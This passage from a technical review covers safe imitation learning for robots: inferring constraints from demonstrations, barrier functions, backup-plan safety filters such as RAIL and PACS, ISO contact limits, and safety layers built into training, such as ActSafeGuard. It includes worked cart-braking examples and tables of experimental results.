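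Safe demonstrations cannot distinguish a constraint against ever hitting a wall from a constraint against every state that leads inevitably to hitting it, because both require the same behaviour. For example, a safe driver never lets a cart travel at 4 metres per second when it is 3 metres from the wall, because it could no longer stop in time. A learner that compares the driver's states with those of a reward-seeking policy will therefore forbid that state as well as contact with the wall.

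The proof assumes perfect optimisation and demonstrations that cover every safe state. Qadri and colleagues tested the result on a simulated car that had to avoid a round obstacle, using about 200 pairs of starting points and goals. The inferred sets resembled the calculated tubes and were larger for a car that could not turn or change speed as quickly.

This is useful for enforcing the constraint on the same machine, since the safe set is otherwise hard to compute. On a different machine, it can be dangerous. The original cart can stop within speed²/4 metres, but one that brakes at only 1 metre per second squared needs twice that distance. If its controller uses the first cart's set, it will allow a speed of 4 metres per second at 4.5 metres from the wall, and the cart will hit the wall at about 2.6 metres per second. A cart with stronger brakes would be safe with the first cart's set but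 would keep farther from the wall than necessary. Training a new policy for the weaker cart under the learned constraint can avoid the collision, because the training accounts for the new brakes.

Anwar and colleagues report that their constraints transferred to robots with different bodies. Qadri and colleagues note that studies of constraint inference commonly use agile systems, which may explain the transfer. If a robot can stop or turn almost instantly, the tube is barely larger than the obstacle. Qadri and colleagues suggest recovering the original constraint by learning from machines with different dynamics and keeping only the states that are forbidden for all of them.

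### Barrier functions from demonstrations

Some researchers infer a *barrier function* instead, which also limits how fast the system may approach danger. It assigns each state a number h(s), positive for safe states and negative for unsafe ones. In every state, some action must lead to a next state s′ with

h(s′) ≥ h(s) − α · h(s),

where α is between 0 and 1 in the simplest version. With α = 0.1, a system at h = 1 may fall no lower than 0.9 in the next step. The permitted drop shrinks near the boundary, so the system never crosses it.

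*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) builds on the multi-task approach, in which a classifier learns to distinguish the demonstrators' states from those of a reward-seeking policy. *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation* (Vishwakarma, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) combines constraint inference and imitation in one loop. It adapts adversarial imitation methods such as GAIL by giving the classifier the form of a barrier function, h. Training pushes h above zero in the demonstrator's states and below zero in the learner's. The policy then receives a higher reward for transitions that satisfy the barrier condition by a wide margin.

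Vishwakarma and colleagues' method needs only the states in the demonstrations, not the actions, and nobody has to label anything as unsafe. But it assumes that everything the learner does is unsafe, which becomes less accurate as the learner improves. They acknowledge that the method can suppress safe behaviour if the demonstrations cover only a few strategies.

They trained policies in simulation and tested them on a small real car, with 20 runs per method. GAIL collided in 10 runs, and MPAIL, a related method that plans ahead, collided in 6. Neither collided when it used a barrier function, but the GAIL version reached its goal only once, while the MPAIL version reached it 13 times. The drop in collisions is clear, but 20 runs without a collision are still compatible with a collision rate of up to 14 per cent. The policies also collided during training in simulation, and training encourages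 the barrier condition but does not verify it in every state.

### Learning from safe data alone

Most of these methods need a model of the dynamics, a learner that makes mistakes, or recordings of unsafe behaviour. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) presents a method that needs none of these, although it assumes a known reward. The method trains a model of the dynamics on the safe demonstrations, then slightly alters the demonstrator's actions and uses the model to predict the outcome. If the altered actions would have earned more, including the reward expected afterwards, the method treats them as forbidden. This conclusion is certain if the demonstrator is optimal and both the model and the estimates of future reward are exact, because the demonstrator would have chosen the better actions if they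 had been allowed.

The algorithm also searches for points where the demonstrator could have raised the reward with a small change but did not. The constraint's boundary probably runs through these points.

On five simulated robots, the inferred constraints led to 35 to 97 per cent fewer violations than ICSDICE, an earlier method that also used 200,000 recorded steps from potentially unsafe policies. In the best case, the robot violated the constraint in 2.8 steps per 1,000, compared with 87.5 for ICSDICE. In four mazes, the robot still violated the constraint in 4 to 9 per cent of steps. Some of these violations occurred because the controller cut corners, which it did in three of the mazes even when the planner was given the true constraint. Zhang and colleagues list the learned model's accuracy away from the demonstrations as a limitation, and a new task is likely to take the robot into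 such areas.

In a simpler test, the algorithm had to find a single number, the furthest point to which a four-legged robot may move backwards. The true limit was −3. Zhang and colleagues' method estimated −2.05, and ICSDICE estimated −3.99. The errors are almost the same size, but Zhang and colleagues' estimate only keeps the robot out of some permitted space, while ICSDICE's lets it move well into the forbidden area.

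Exact enforcement cannot correct this kind of error. A controller that stops the robot at −3.99 without fail still permits every position between −3.99 and −3, and the policy will learn to go there if it earns more reward. The safety guarantee therefore depends on how accurate the inferred constraint is. A margin helps if engineers know how large the error can be, but they can't determine that from the demonstrations alone. This is a good reason to prefer constraints that people can read. An engineer who knows the robot's surroundings can see that −3.99 is wrong and correct it, but would struggle to find the same mistake in the parameters of a neural network.

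## How can a hard constraint be enforced while the policy runs?

A *safety filter* is a program that checks each action the policy proposes against a stated constraint before the action reaches the motors. It passes on safe actions unchanged and replaces the others. The policy can be any network, however badly trained, because the guarantee doesn't depend on what it proposes.

The check has to account for future states, because a cart can already be moving too fast to stop in time while it is still far from the wall. But if the filter always keeps a backup plan, it doesn't need to compute the whole safe set.

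### Why one backup plan is enough

At each control step, a filter of this kind does the following:

1. It takes the policy's proposed action and uses a model to predict the next state.
2. It computes a backup plan from that state, such as full braking to a standstill, and checks that the whole motion satisfies the constraint.
3. If the check succeeds, the machine carries out the proposed action and the filter stores the new plan.
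4. If the check fails, the machine carries out the next action of the plan already stored.

The proof that this works is an induction. Suppose the filter holds a verified plan from the current state. If it accepts the proposed action, it has just verified a plan from the next state. If it rejects the action, the machine follows the stored plan for one step, and the rest of that plan remains verified. In both cases, the constraint holds during the step and the filter has a verified plan afterwards. The machine starts at a standstill, where staying put is a verified plan, so the constraint holds at every later step. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) uses this argument for robot arms that work beside people.

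The plan has to end in a state where the machine can stay safe indefinitely. For a cart or a factory arm this can be a standstill, but a car stopped in the fast lane of a motorway is not safe. The check must also succeed for every possible disturbance.

A filter of this kind can cope with a planner that sometimes fails. In *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018), the machine keeps following its earlier plan whenever the planner finds no new one, so a planning failure may slow the machine down but doesn't cause a constraint violation.

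### The cart's filter

Suppose the cart is 4.5 metres from the wall and moving at 4 metres per second, and its controller chooses a new action every 0.1 seconds. The policy proposes to accelerate at 1 metre per second squared. During the step, the cart would travel

4 × 0.1 + ½ × 1 × 0.1² = 0.405 metres

and reach 4.1 metres per second. It would then be 4.095 metres from the wall, but full braking from that speed takes 4.1²/4 = 4.20 metres. The backup plan falls short by about 11 centimetres, so the filter rejects the action.

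The largest acceleration a that the filter can accept leaves exactly enough room to stop:

(4 + 0.1a)² / 4 = 4.1 − 0.005a, which gives a ≈ 0.48.

If the cart accelerates at 0.48, it is 4.098 metres from the wall after the step and needs 4.097 metres to stop. From then on, the filter accepts only full or nearly full braking, and the cart stops about a millimetre from the wall.

Filters differ in how they replace a rejected action. Some choose the closest action that passes the check, which here is an acceleration of 0.48. Others carry out the backup plan, which here is to brake fully. If the policy keeps proposing an acceleration of 1, the second filter brakes fully for 0.4 seconds, until the cart has slowed to 3.2 metres per second, and then lets it accelerate again. Both filters are safe, but the second gives a much rougher ride.

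A filter that runs more often can intervene later. With a control period of 0.01 seconds, it would still accept an acceleration of 1 at 4.5 metres, because it could correct the cart at the next step. Engineers therefore often run the filter at a much higher rate than the policy.

All these calculations assume that the brakes deliver 2 metres per second squared. If they really deliver 1.5, the cart that accelerated at 0.48 and then braked fully reaches the wall with

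speed² = 4.048² − 2 × 1.5 × 4.098 ≈ 4.1,

so it hits the wall at about 2 metres per second. The filter checked every action correctly, and the proof contains no error, but both apply to a cart with better brakes. The opposite mistake is harmless. If the filter assumed 1.5 and the brakes turned out to be stronger, the cart would lose only some time, since it could creep forward after slowing down.

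### Barrier functions, reachable sets and predictive filters

Engineers have several ways to carry out the look-ahead check. One is to choose a barrier function h and enforce its condition on each action. For the cart, a suitable choice is h = distance − speed²/4. The filter then solves a small optimisation problem at every step:

minimise (a − a_proposed)² subject to h(s′) ≥ (1 − α) · h(s).

At 4.5 metres and 4 metres per second, h is 0.5. With α = 1, the condition only requires h to stay at or above zero, so the limit is again 0.48. With α = 0.1, h must stay at or above 0.45, and the cart must already brake at about 1.75 metres per second squared. A small α therefore makes the filter intervene earlier and more gently.

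Many filters use a continuous-time version of the condition, which limits how fast h can fall. For the cart moving at speed v, h changes at a rate of −v − (v/2) · a. Because the action a enters linearly and the filter minimises a squared difference, the problem is a *quadratic program*, which a computer can solve in well under a millisecond for a typical arm. But the continuous version assumes that the filter corrects the action at every instant. If h may fall at 10 times its value per second, the condition allows an acceleration of 0.5. Holding that acceleration for 0.1 seconds takes the cart 3 millimetres outside the safe set, so a controller that works in steps needs a small extra margin.

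The hard part is finding a valid h. The distance to the wall alone, for example, is not a valid h. With α = 0.1, the distance may shrink by at most a tenth in each step, so the filter lets the cart coast from 4.5 metres to 4.1 and then to 3.7. In the next step, the cart may travel at most 0.37 metres, but it travels 0.39 even with full braking. The quadratic program has no solution, and a collision is already unavoidable. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, say the main difficulty with barrier functions is that a geometric constraint alone doesn't ensure that the machine will always have a strong enough action available.

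*Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* computes the largest safe set on a grid in advance, so the set does not have to be guessed. The filter can then let the policy run unchanged inside the set and switch to a safety controller at its boundary.

A *predictive filter* plans a short trajectory at every step instead. The first action of this trajectory should be as close as possible to the policy's proposal, every later state must satisfy the constraint, and the last state must lie in a small set that engineers have already shown to be safe. Schoellig and colleagues compare the costs of the three constructions as follows:

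| Construction | Prepared in advance | Done at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Hamilton–Jacobi reachability | The largest safe set, on a grid | Look up a stored value |
| Barrier function | A function h, usually for a smaller safe set | Solve for one action |
| Predictive filter | A small set of safe end states | Plan a whole trajectory |

Predictive filters suit machines with many variables because the end set can be small and simple, and planning extends it to a much larger region. The planning problem is easy if the dynamics are linear, but most robots have nonlinear dynamics, so the computer has to solve a harder problem before the next action is due.

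Model uncertainty weakens the guarantee in a way that depends on the design. The 2018 predictive filter surrounds each plan with a tube that widens over time and contains the true trajectory with a chosen probability, and it keeps the whole tube within the constraint. The constraint is therefore guaranteed only with that probability (a chance constraint), unless the model error has a known upper limit.

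### RAIL

In 2024, Jung and colleagues built RAIL, one of the first filters of this kind for modern imitation policies. It supervises a *diffusion policy*, which starts from random numbers and refines them step by step into a sequence of actions. The robot carries out the first 8 or 16 actions of each sequence after RAIL has checked that they cause no collision and that a stopping manoeuvre exists at the end of them.

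A robot hand moving at 2 metres per second covers 20 centimetres in a tenth of a second, so it could pass through a wine glass between two checks. To cover the whole motion, RAIL divides it into short intervals, calculates the range of angles each joint can have in each interval, and encloses all the space the arm could sweep through. The calculation needs an upper limit on each joint's acceleration, which Jung and colleagues took from the demonstrations and increased slightly. If the policy commanded an acceleration above this limit, the enclosure could be too small.

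In the medium-sized of two simulated mazes, they compared RAIL with the diffusion policy alone, with the backup planner alone, and with a diffusion policy that a learned classifier steered away from danger:

| Method | Runs that reached the goal | Runs that did so safely | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | 100% | 15% | 278 |
| Diffusion policy with classifier | 100% | 18% | 285 |
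| Backup planner alone | 58% | 58% | 692 |
| RAIL | 97% | 97% | 310 |

With the filter, almost all successful runs were also safe, but they took about 11 per cent more steps. Neither component could do this alone, because the policy ignored the constraint and the backup planner often got stuck. The unfiltered policy looks worse in this test than it would in ordinary use, because Jung and colleagues deliberately introduced a safety rule at run time that the training data did not respect, so the policy could not have learned it. The result is good evidence that a filter can add a new constraint to an existing policy, but weaker evidence about how unsafe policies are when their demonstrators obeyed the rule.

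The effect was much less consistent when a simulated arm, trained on safe demonstrations, had to pick a can out of clutter and place it in a bin. Jung and colleagues trained eight policies in each of four configurations and measured how the filter changed the share of safe and successful runs. The change ranged from a loss of 18 percentage points to a gain of 16, and the averages for the four configurations ranged from −7.2 to +9.3 points.

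Both kinds of policy did better with the filter when they carried out 8 actions at a time instead of 16. This may be because RAIL accepts or rejects each sequence as a whole, so one unsafe action near the end of a long sequence makes it discard all the useful ones before it. The policy and the filter also often conflicted. Filtered diffusion policies needed nearly twice as many steps as unfiltered ones because they repeatedly proposed unsafe motions until one passed the check.

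### When a filter leads the policy into unfamiliar states

A cloned policy is reliable only near the states in its training data, and a filter can push the robot away from those states. Suppose a robot arm has learned to carry a sponge to a basket in a straight line. If someone puts a box in the way, the filter steers the arm around it, into positions that no demonstration included. The policy may then output useless actions, and the filter can't complete the task because it only prevents collisions. This is the same distribution shift that makes errors compound, but here the filter causes it.

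Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, try to prevent this by changing only the robot's speed. Their filter, PACS, turns the policy's next few actions into a smooth path and moves the arm along it. Up to a thousand times a second, it calculates where the arm and any nearby person or object could be during the next moment and while the arm then brakes to a stop. If a collision is possible, the arm brakes without leaving the path. The policy receives camera images and joint angles but no speeds, so its input doesn't show whether the arm is moving quickly, slowly or not at all.

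The simulation experiments used three tasks from robomimic, a standard set of tests for robot arms, and added a moving ball to each. The arm had to lift a block, move a can, and fit a square nut onto a peg. Each figure is the percentage of 100 runs that succeeded.

| Method | Lift | Can | Square | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, original controller | 100 | 99 | 74 | 91 |
| No filter, PACS's controller | 92 | 83 | 34 | 70 |
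| PACS, no contact while moving | 97 | 80 | 30 | 69 |
| PACS, only low-energy contact | 93 | 85 | 38 | 72 |
| Barrier-function filter | 11 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Römer and colleagues conclude that braking along the path has no significant effect on success. This is true when the comparison is their own controller with the filter switched off, which succeeded in 70 per cent of runs. The original controller succeeded in 91 per cent, about 20 points more than the complete system. They attribute most of this loss to small errors in converting hand positions into joint angles. An engineer adding PACS to a working robot would have to accept that loss or fix the conversion.

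PACS was also tested on a real arm that sorted blocks next to a person, took blocks from a person's hand, and put a forkful of food into a mouth. The quantitative feeding tests used a printed face with an opening for the mouth. With the filter off, the policies completed 79 per cent of runs on average but violated a safety condition in every run. With PACS, they completed 80 per cent and violated no safety condition. Both figures come from the same controller, so the comparison isolates the filter's effect. In the sorting task, PACS succeeded in 80 per cent of 30 runs and a barrier-function filter in 43 per cent, a smaller gap than in simulation.

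These tests suit a filter that can only brake the arm, because the person or the ball eventually moves out of the way. If a box permanently blocks the path, the arm will stop in front of it and stay there. Römer and colleagues leave such obstacles to future work.

Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested this case in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, using a filter that steers around the obstacle. They changed the demonstrations so that the policy could continue the task after the filter intervenes. A real robot arm had to put a sponge into a basket or close a drawer, and an obstacle blocked the direct path in every run. They trained each of two vision-language-action models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, on 200 demonstrations per task. Each percentage below is the share of 20 runs that were both safe and successful.

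| Demonstrations and filter | π0.5: sponge | π0.5: drawer | GR00T: sponge | GR00T: drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct paths, no filter | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Direct paths, filter | 5% | 5% | 40% | 40% |
| Varied paths, filter | 65% | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Paths around obstacles, filter | 75% | 90% | 75% | 90% |

Without the filter, π0.5 completed 30 and 45 per cent of runs but collided every time. The filter prevented the collisions, but the policy then almost never succeeded. Adding demonstrations that curved to the left or right restored most of the successes, even though people had recorded them with no obstacle in the path. With the amount of data held constant, success in the sponge task rose as the demonstrations covered more ways around the obstacle.

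Huang and colleagues found that π0.5 still needed a filter in the sponge task after such varied training. Without the filter, 80 per cent of runs were free of collisions after training on varied paths, and 65 per cent after training on paths around obstacles. With unfamiliar obstacles, the figures fell to 50 and 35 per cent. With the filter, every run was free of collisions in both settings. However, the filter represented only the end of the arm, so its guarantee did not cover the rest of the robot, including the elbow and forearm.

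Braking along the path works with existing demonstrations, but only if the obstacle eventually moves away. Steering around the obstacle also works when it is permanent, but someone has to record suitable demonstrations first.

### Limits on speed and contact beside people

A robot beside a person often can't guarantee that they will never touch, because the person may walk into it. Safety standards therefore specify what the robot must do when contact is possible. ISO, the international standards organisation, issued a technical specification for this, ISO/TS 15066 (ISO, 2016). According to The Robot Report, a trade publication, the 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, includes requirements that used to be in that specification. The contents list for the second part of the new edition shows clauses on two methods (ISO, 2025). ISO still lists the 2016 specification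 as published but due for revision.

The first method, *speed and separation monitoring*, requires the robot to stop before a person can reach it. Suppose a robot hand moves towards someone at 1 metre per second, reacts after 0.05 seconds and then needs 0.25 seconds to stop. It travels 0.175 metres before stopping. Thumm and colleagues assume that people move at up to 1.6 metres per second, so the person can cover another 0.48 metres in that time. The robot must therefore trigger the stop when they are about 0.66 metres apart. At half the speed and with the same brakes, this distance falls to about 0.34 metres, so a robot that slows down early can keep working much closer to people.

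*Power and force limiting* lets a robot touch a person if the contact is too weak to hurt. The limit depends on the body part and on whether the robot could trap that part against something. For their tasks, Römer and colleagues used limits of 0.014 joules for a hand that the gripper could trap, 0.265 joules for a hand free to move away, and 0.001 joules for an eye. A mass m moving at speed v has kinetic energy ½mv², so if the arm's effective mass is 4 kilograms, these limits correspond to speeds of about 8, 36 and 2 centimetres per second.

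This example also shows why a single speed limit is not enough. According to Thumm and colleagues, the final draft of the current standard had a reduced-speed mode that treated any contact below 0.25 metres per second as safe. At that speed, a 4-kilogram mass carries 0.125 joules, about nine times the limit for a trapped hand. They object that contact in this mode can exceed force limits if the robot is heavy, and that the mode is suitable only for blunt surfaces. They also criticise the draft's simple formula for the moving mass, which takes half the robot's total mass regardless of the robot's position.

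The SARA shield filter calculates where each part of the robot and the person could be. If they could touch, it checks whether the robot might trap the person and slows the arm until its energy is below the limit for that kind of contact. This lets the robot move faster than a filter that always assumes the worst kind of contact. But the guarantee depends on the assumed human speed, and a startled person can move a hand faster than 1.6 metres per second.

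The ISO (2025) standard excludes medical and healthcare uses, consumer products, and service robots in places open to the public. It therefore does not cover a feeding robot like the one Römer and colleagues tested, although the robot's designers can still use the same methods. Meeting this industrial standard also does not show that a robot is safe in a home, where children and pets behave differently from trained workers.

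### Stalling and overcaution

A filter can satisfy every constraint and still prevent the robot from doing its job. Kim and colleagues identify the backup plan as one cause. Many filters accept an action only if the robot could safely switch to the backup plan after taking it. Otherwise they reject the action, even if continuing the task would be safe.

Kim and colleagues demonstrate this with a simulated robot in a narrow hallway. An obstacle as wide as the hallway travels along it repeatedly at 3 metres per second, twice the robot's top speed. The robot's backup plan is to return to a recess in the wall, where the obstacle can't hit it. To reach the goal, the robot must pass a point after which it can no longer get back in time, although it can still reach the goal before the obstacle arrives. Two of the three filters they compared never let the robot pass this point, so it retreated to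 the recess each time the obstacle approached and never reached the goal.

The third filter, gatekeeper, also checks later times for switching to the backup plan. Its checks extended up to 10 seconds ahead and showed that the robot could reach the goal and stay there safely. The robot therefore waited for the obstacle to pass once and then completed its task. Kim and colleagues prove that, with the same backup plan, gatekeeper never rejects an action that the simpler of the other two filters, model predictive shielding, would accept. Checking many switching times takes more computation, but running the checks in parallel kept the average time about the same, at 1.3 milliseconds.

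Looking further ahead is harder with an imitation policy because the filter has to predict what the policy will do several seconds from now, and a policy that uses a camera will decide that from images that don't exist yet. Jung and colleagues report the same limitation in RAIL, which has to predict the policy's next observation. Sequences of planned actions help, but they typically cover only a second or two.

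The choice of backup plan also matters. In traffic, moving into an empty lane can help where stopping does not, but this plan fails once another car occupies the lane.

### What the filter has to know

With a filter, the policy doesn't have to enforce the constraint by itself. But *To Do or Not to Do* (2026) points out that most of these methods require known dynamics, which engineers often lack when they turn to imitation learning. Models of an arm moving through empty space are usually good, but nobody has an equally reliable model of how a wet plate slips or a cable bends.

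The filter also needs accurate information about the current state. If the cart's sensor reads 4.5 metres when the true distance is 4.4, an acceleration of 0.48 followed by full braking ends in a collision at about 0.6 metres per second. Delays have the same effect, because at 4 metres per second a measurement a tenth of a second old is off by 40 centimetres. Gao and colleagues therefore require fresh state estimates with justified limits on their error, and a fallback if the optimisation fails. If the cart's distance may be wrong by up to 10 centimetres, the filter can subtract 10 centimetres from every reading and remain safe. With learned perception, the filter usually can't make this correction because nobody knows how large the error may be.

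Backup plans help when the state has many variables. In another test, Kim and colleagues simulated a car on a motorway with eight state variables. A grid with 100 values for each variable would have 10^16 cells, whereas checking a three-second backup manoeuvre every 0.05 seconds takes only 60 steps. However, the filter treats a state as unsafe if its backup plan fails there, even if another manoeuvre would work.

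The filter must also stay in place for as long as the machine operates. Cao and Borrelli stress that the guarantee applies to the filtered actions, not to the policy alone. They add that a poor policy triggers frequent, large corrections, which can take the machine far from its intended behaviour. When Jung and colleagues trained the policy for longer in the maze, the filter intervened less often, although this training contained no information about safety. A better policy therefore gets more done under the same filter, but the filter must still correct its remaining errors.

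## What is gained by building the constraint into training?

A safety filter already works with any policy, so building the constraint into training must add some benefit to justify the extra computation. It could help the policy complete more tasks under the same filter, or make the policy safe enough to run without one.

If a safety filter is added after training, the robot executes a different policy from the one the engineers trained, so the filter can move a robot arm into states the policy wasn't trained on. A policy trained with the filter active can learn what to do after a correction.

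### How the error grows with the length of a run

Geiger and Straehle prove how much training with the constraint can matter. They study a *safety layer*, a final stage of the policy that replaces unsafe actions with safe ones. They compare a policy trained with the layer to one that receives it only in execution. Both are safe in execution, so they are compared on how well they imitate the demonstrator. Geiger and Straehle measure this by a quantity that the demonstrator tries to keep low, such as the time spent out of position on the road.

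The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, and a cost that depends only on the state and never exceeds c_max per step. The demonstrator always acts safely, and the layer changes only actions that the demonstrator never takes. Let ρ(s, a) be the share of a run that a policy spends in state s taking action a. Training brings each policy close to the demonstrator in the sense that

½ Σ |ρ_policy(s, a) − ρ_demonstrator(s, a)| ≤ ε.

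For the policy that trains with the layer, ρ_policy already includes the layer's corrections, so the same condition holds in execution. The total cost of a run is T times the average cost under ρ, and the two averages can differ by at most 2ε · c_max. The total therefore differs from the demonstrator's by at most

2εT · c_max.

The other policy met the condition without the layer, but adding the layer changes ρ. Geiger and Straehle construct an example in which the error grows with T² as a result. The demonstrator follows another car at a constant distance. The policy does the same, except that it accelerates by mistake with a small probability δ at each step. Without the layer, it gets too close to the car in front and then drops back, as it learned to do. With the layer, which prevents it from getting too close, the only safe action left is to pull onto the side strip. No training run went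 there, so the policy hasn't learned to return and stays there for the rest of the run.

If δ is 1 in 10,000 and a run has 1,000 steps, the car is out of position for an average of about 0.3 steps per run without the layer and about 48 with the layer added. Doubling the length of the run doubles the first number and almost quadruples the second.

The error can't grow faster than T². In the states that the demonstrator visits, the added layer never increases the gap between the policy's choices and the demonstrator's, because it only moves probability away from actions the demonstrator never takes. Each step therefore adds at most a fixed amount to the difference between the states they reach, and summing this growing difference over the run gives a bound of

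4εT² · c_max / ν,

where ν is the share of time the demonstrator spends in its rarest state. This bound is often too loose to be useful. With ε = 0.0001, ν = 0.01 and 1,000 steps, it is 40 times the highest cost that a run can have.

The linear bound also holds only for training methods that compare the policy's own runs with the demonstrator's, as GAIL does, so it doesn't cover behaviour cloning with a safety layer. Comparing the two policies assumes that both reach the same ε, although a safety layer can make training harder. Geiger and Straehle acknowledge that their layer is discontinuous and may add to the instability of adversarial training.

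### Inferring safe actions from a few checks

Training through a layer requires calculating how a change in the network's parameters affects the executed action. An early design, OptLayer by Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana (2017), outputs the action closest to the policy's proposal that satisfies the constraints. This works well for a policy that proposes a single action. But if the policy draws its actions from a bell curve, OptLayer moves many unsafe proposals to the same point on the edge of the safe set, so the executed actions no longer have an ordinary probability density to train with.

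Geiger and Straehle's layer divides the possible actions into boxes and moves proposals from unsafe boxes into safe ones. Suppose the cart is 4.2 metres from the wall at 4 metres per second and can choose accelerations from −2 to 1, in boxes 0.5 wide. It must brake at about 0.99 or harder, so only the boxes between −2 and −1 are entirely safe. The layer leaves proposals in those boxes alone and moves any other proposal to the same relative position in the nearest safe box, so −0.2 becomes −1.2. Five proposals lead to the executed action −1.2: −1.2, −0.7, −0.2, 0.3 and 0.8. The probability density of the executed action is the sum of the densities of these proposals, which the program can calculate and differentiate.

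Each box contains infinitely many actions, but the layer can check only a few of them. One solution is to use a limit on how quickly the danger can change as the action changes. If the cart brakes at 1.25 metres per second squared, the centre of the box from −1.5 to −1, it stops 5.2 centimetres before the wall. Reducing the braking by 1 metre per second squared moves the stopping point at most 21 centimetres closer to the wall, so the limit guarantees that every action within 0.249 of the centre is safe. The box extends 0.25 to each side, so this check narrowly rejects it, even though the whole box is safe.

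The alternative is to check only the corners of each box, which is enough when the dynamics are linear and the measure of danger is convex, because the most dangerous action is then always at a corner. The cart can stop in time from both ends of this box, so the corner check accepts it. The first method covers more kinds of dynamics but becomes very conservative over many steps. If differences can grow by 10 per cent per step, the limit on the rate of change grows 117-fold over 50 steps, so the boxes must shrink. When no complete box is safe, the policy follows a stored backup plan.

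Geiger and Straehle tested this on recordings of about 1,500 cars on a German motorway. The policy drove one simulated car while the others repeated their recorded movements. These are the results for the more flexible of two types of policy:

| Method | Average deviation from the human driver | Runs with a crash or off the road |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL, no layer | 0.44 | 11% |
| GAIL with a collision penalty | 0.53 | 11% |
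| Layer only in execution | 0.59 | 0% |
| Layer in training, corner check | 0.58 | 0% |
| Layer in training, rate-of-change check | 0.57 | 0% |

The layer prevented every crash whether or not the policy had trained with it. Training with it reduced the deviation by only 2 to 3 per cent, a gap that Geiger and Straehle call "rather narrow". The test measured deviation over four seconds, which may be too short for the quadratic growth to matter.

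The method is also far from practical for most robots. Calculating one safe set took about 1.5 seconds on an ordinary processor, which is too slow for driving. The grid had only two dimensions, acceleration along and across the road. An arm with seven joints would need ten million boxes, at ten per joint.

### ActSafeGuard

Ma and colleagues avoid the grid by changing how the policy generates its actions. Their method, ActSafeGuard, applies to *flow-matching* policies such as π0.5. A flow-matching policy starts with a random sequence of actions, x₀, and turns it into a useful one in N small steps. At each step, the network predicts a direction v and the program adds v/N. ActSafeGuard changes this as follows:

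1. It draws the random starting sequence from inside the permitted limits.
2. It takes the network's proposed step, d = v/N.
3. For limits of the form aᵢ · x ≤ bᵢ, it calculates the fraction of d that would reach the nearest one:

   α = min over i of (bᵢ − aᵢ · x) / (aᵢ · d), counting only limits that d moves towards.

4. It adds the whole step if α is at least 1, and otherwise only α · d, which ends exactly on the limit.

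The sequence starts inside the limits and no step crosses one, so the final sequence is inside them too.

The same operation is active in training. Suppose joint 1 may not go beyond 1.0, the two joints are at (0.9, 0.2), and the network proposes the step (0.2, 0.1). Only half of it fits, so the actual step is (0.1, 0.05). If the step towards the demonstrator's action is (0.1, 0.1), joint 2 has moved too little. Writing d₁ and d₂ for the two parts of the proposal, the shortened step is

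(0.1, 0.1 · d₂/d₁).

Making the proposal longer in the same direction leaves the error unchanged. The error falls only if d₂ increases or d₁ decreases, so training turns the proposal to run along the limit. Ma and colleagues call this boundary sliding.

They compared ActSafeGuard with two corrections that leave training unchanged. *Projection* moves the sequence back inside the limits during generation, and *truncation* clips it afterwards. The table gives average success rates across the four simulated tasks and two kinds of limits from their earlier test, with 100 runs for each combination.

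| Method | π0.5 | Fast-WAM |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 75.3% | 83.3% |
| Projection | 75.5% | 75.9% |
| Truncation | 77.0% | 80.6% |
| ActSafeGuard | 80.9% | 82.5% |

All three constrained methods kept 100 per cent of steps within the limits. ActSafeGuard had the highest success rate of the three, but it beat simple truncation by only 2 to 4 points, and the smaller gap could easily be due to chance. With π0.5, truncation did slightly better than no constraint. The mismatch therefore did little harm in these tests, perhaps because most of the corrections were small.

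Training with a layer that is added incorrectly can produce far worse results than training without it. Ma and colleagues trained a version that treats the shortening factor as a constant when calculating gradients. On the shoe task with speed limits, this reduced success from 98 to 3 per cent, while truncating the output of a policy trained without the layer achieved 90 per cent. On the cup task with only position limits, success fell by just 2 percentage points.

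The guarantee covers the commands the policy sends, and someone still has to specify the limits. Fixed limits on acceleration, for example, wouldn't keep the cart from hitting the wall. An engineer would have to lower the upper limit as the cart approaches the wall, using a calculation like the safety filter's. Bagci, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-form Action Projection for Constrained World Model Planning in Robotics*, do something similar for contact force and speed. They point out that whether an action respects these limits also depends on the current state of the low-level controller that carries it out. At every step, their layer calculates the permitted actions from that state and uses a formula to project the proposed action onto them.

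ActSafeGuard's standard form also requires convex limits. In training, the program is trained on points along the straight line between x₀ and the demonstrator's sequence, and that line can leave the permitted region if the region has an inside corner. Ma and colleagues nevertheless used the method on a real robot in an L-shaped corridor, where it succeeded in all five runs.

### Training a policy to run without the filter

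Cao and Borrelli's method uses a filter only in training, and the finished network runs without it. Training alternates between an imitation step, which moves the policy's actions towards the demonstrator's, and several safety steps, which move them towards the closest actions that the filter would accept.

An ordinary penalty combines both aims in one loss, and the result is a compromise. Suppose the demonstrator braked at 0.8 in some state where the filter requires at least 1. With a penalty weight λ on the squared shortfall, the best compromise is to brake at

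(0.8 + λ) / (1 + λ),

which is 0.982 for λ = 10 and below 1 for any finite weight. With alternating updates, an imitation step might reduce the braking from 1 to 0.9. If each safety step halves the shortfall, three steps reduce it to 0.0125 and eight to 0.0004. Cao and Borrelli slowly increase the number of safety steps during training, so the remaining shortfall approaches zero.

The policy's actions in the training states provably approach the safe sets if the sets are convex, the projections are exact, and each safety step moves the actions consistently towards the safe sets. The last condition is hard to meet with a neural network because all states share the same parameters, so correcting the action in one state also changes actions in others. The proof does not cover states outside the training data.

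The racing test used DAgger to train policies to drive a simulated car, with an automatic controller as the demonstrator. Each trained policy drove without a filter from 120 starting points, for up to 12 laps.

| Driver | Runs with a violation | Lap time |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 26% | 5.171 s |
| Demonstrator with filter | 0% | 5.219 s |
| Plain imitation | 15.3% | 5.144 s |
| Imitation of the filtered demonstrator | 6.7% | 5.189 s |
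| Penalty, best weight | 5.8% | 5.136 s |
| Alternating updates | 1.0% | 5.139 s |

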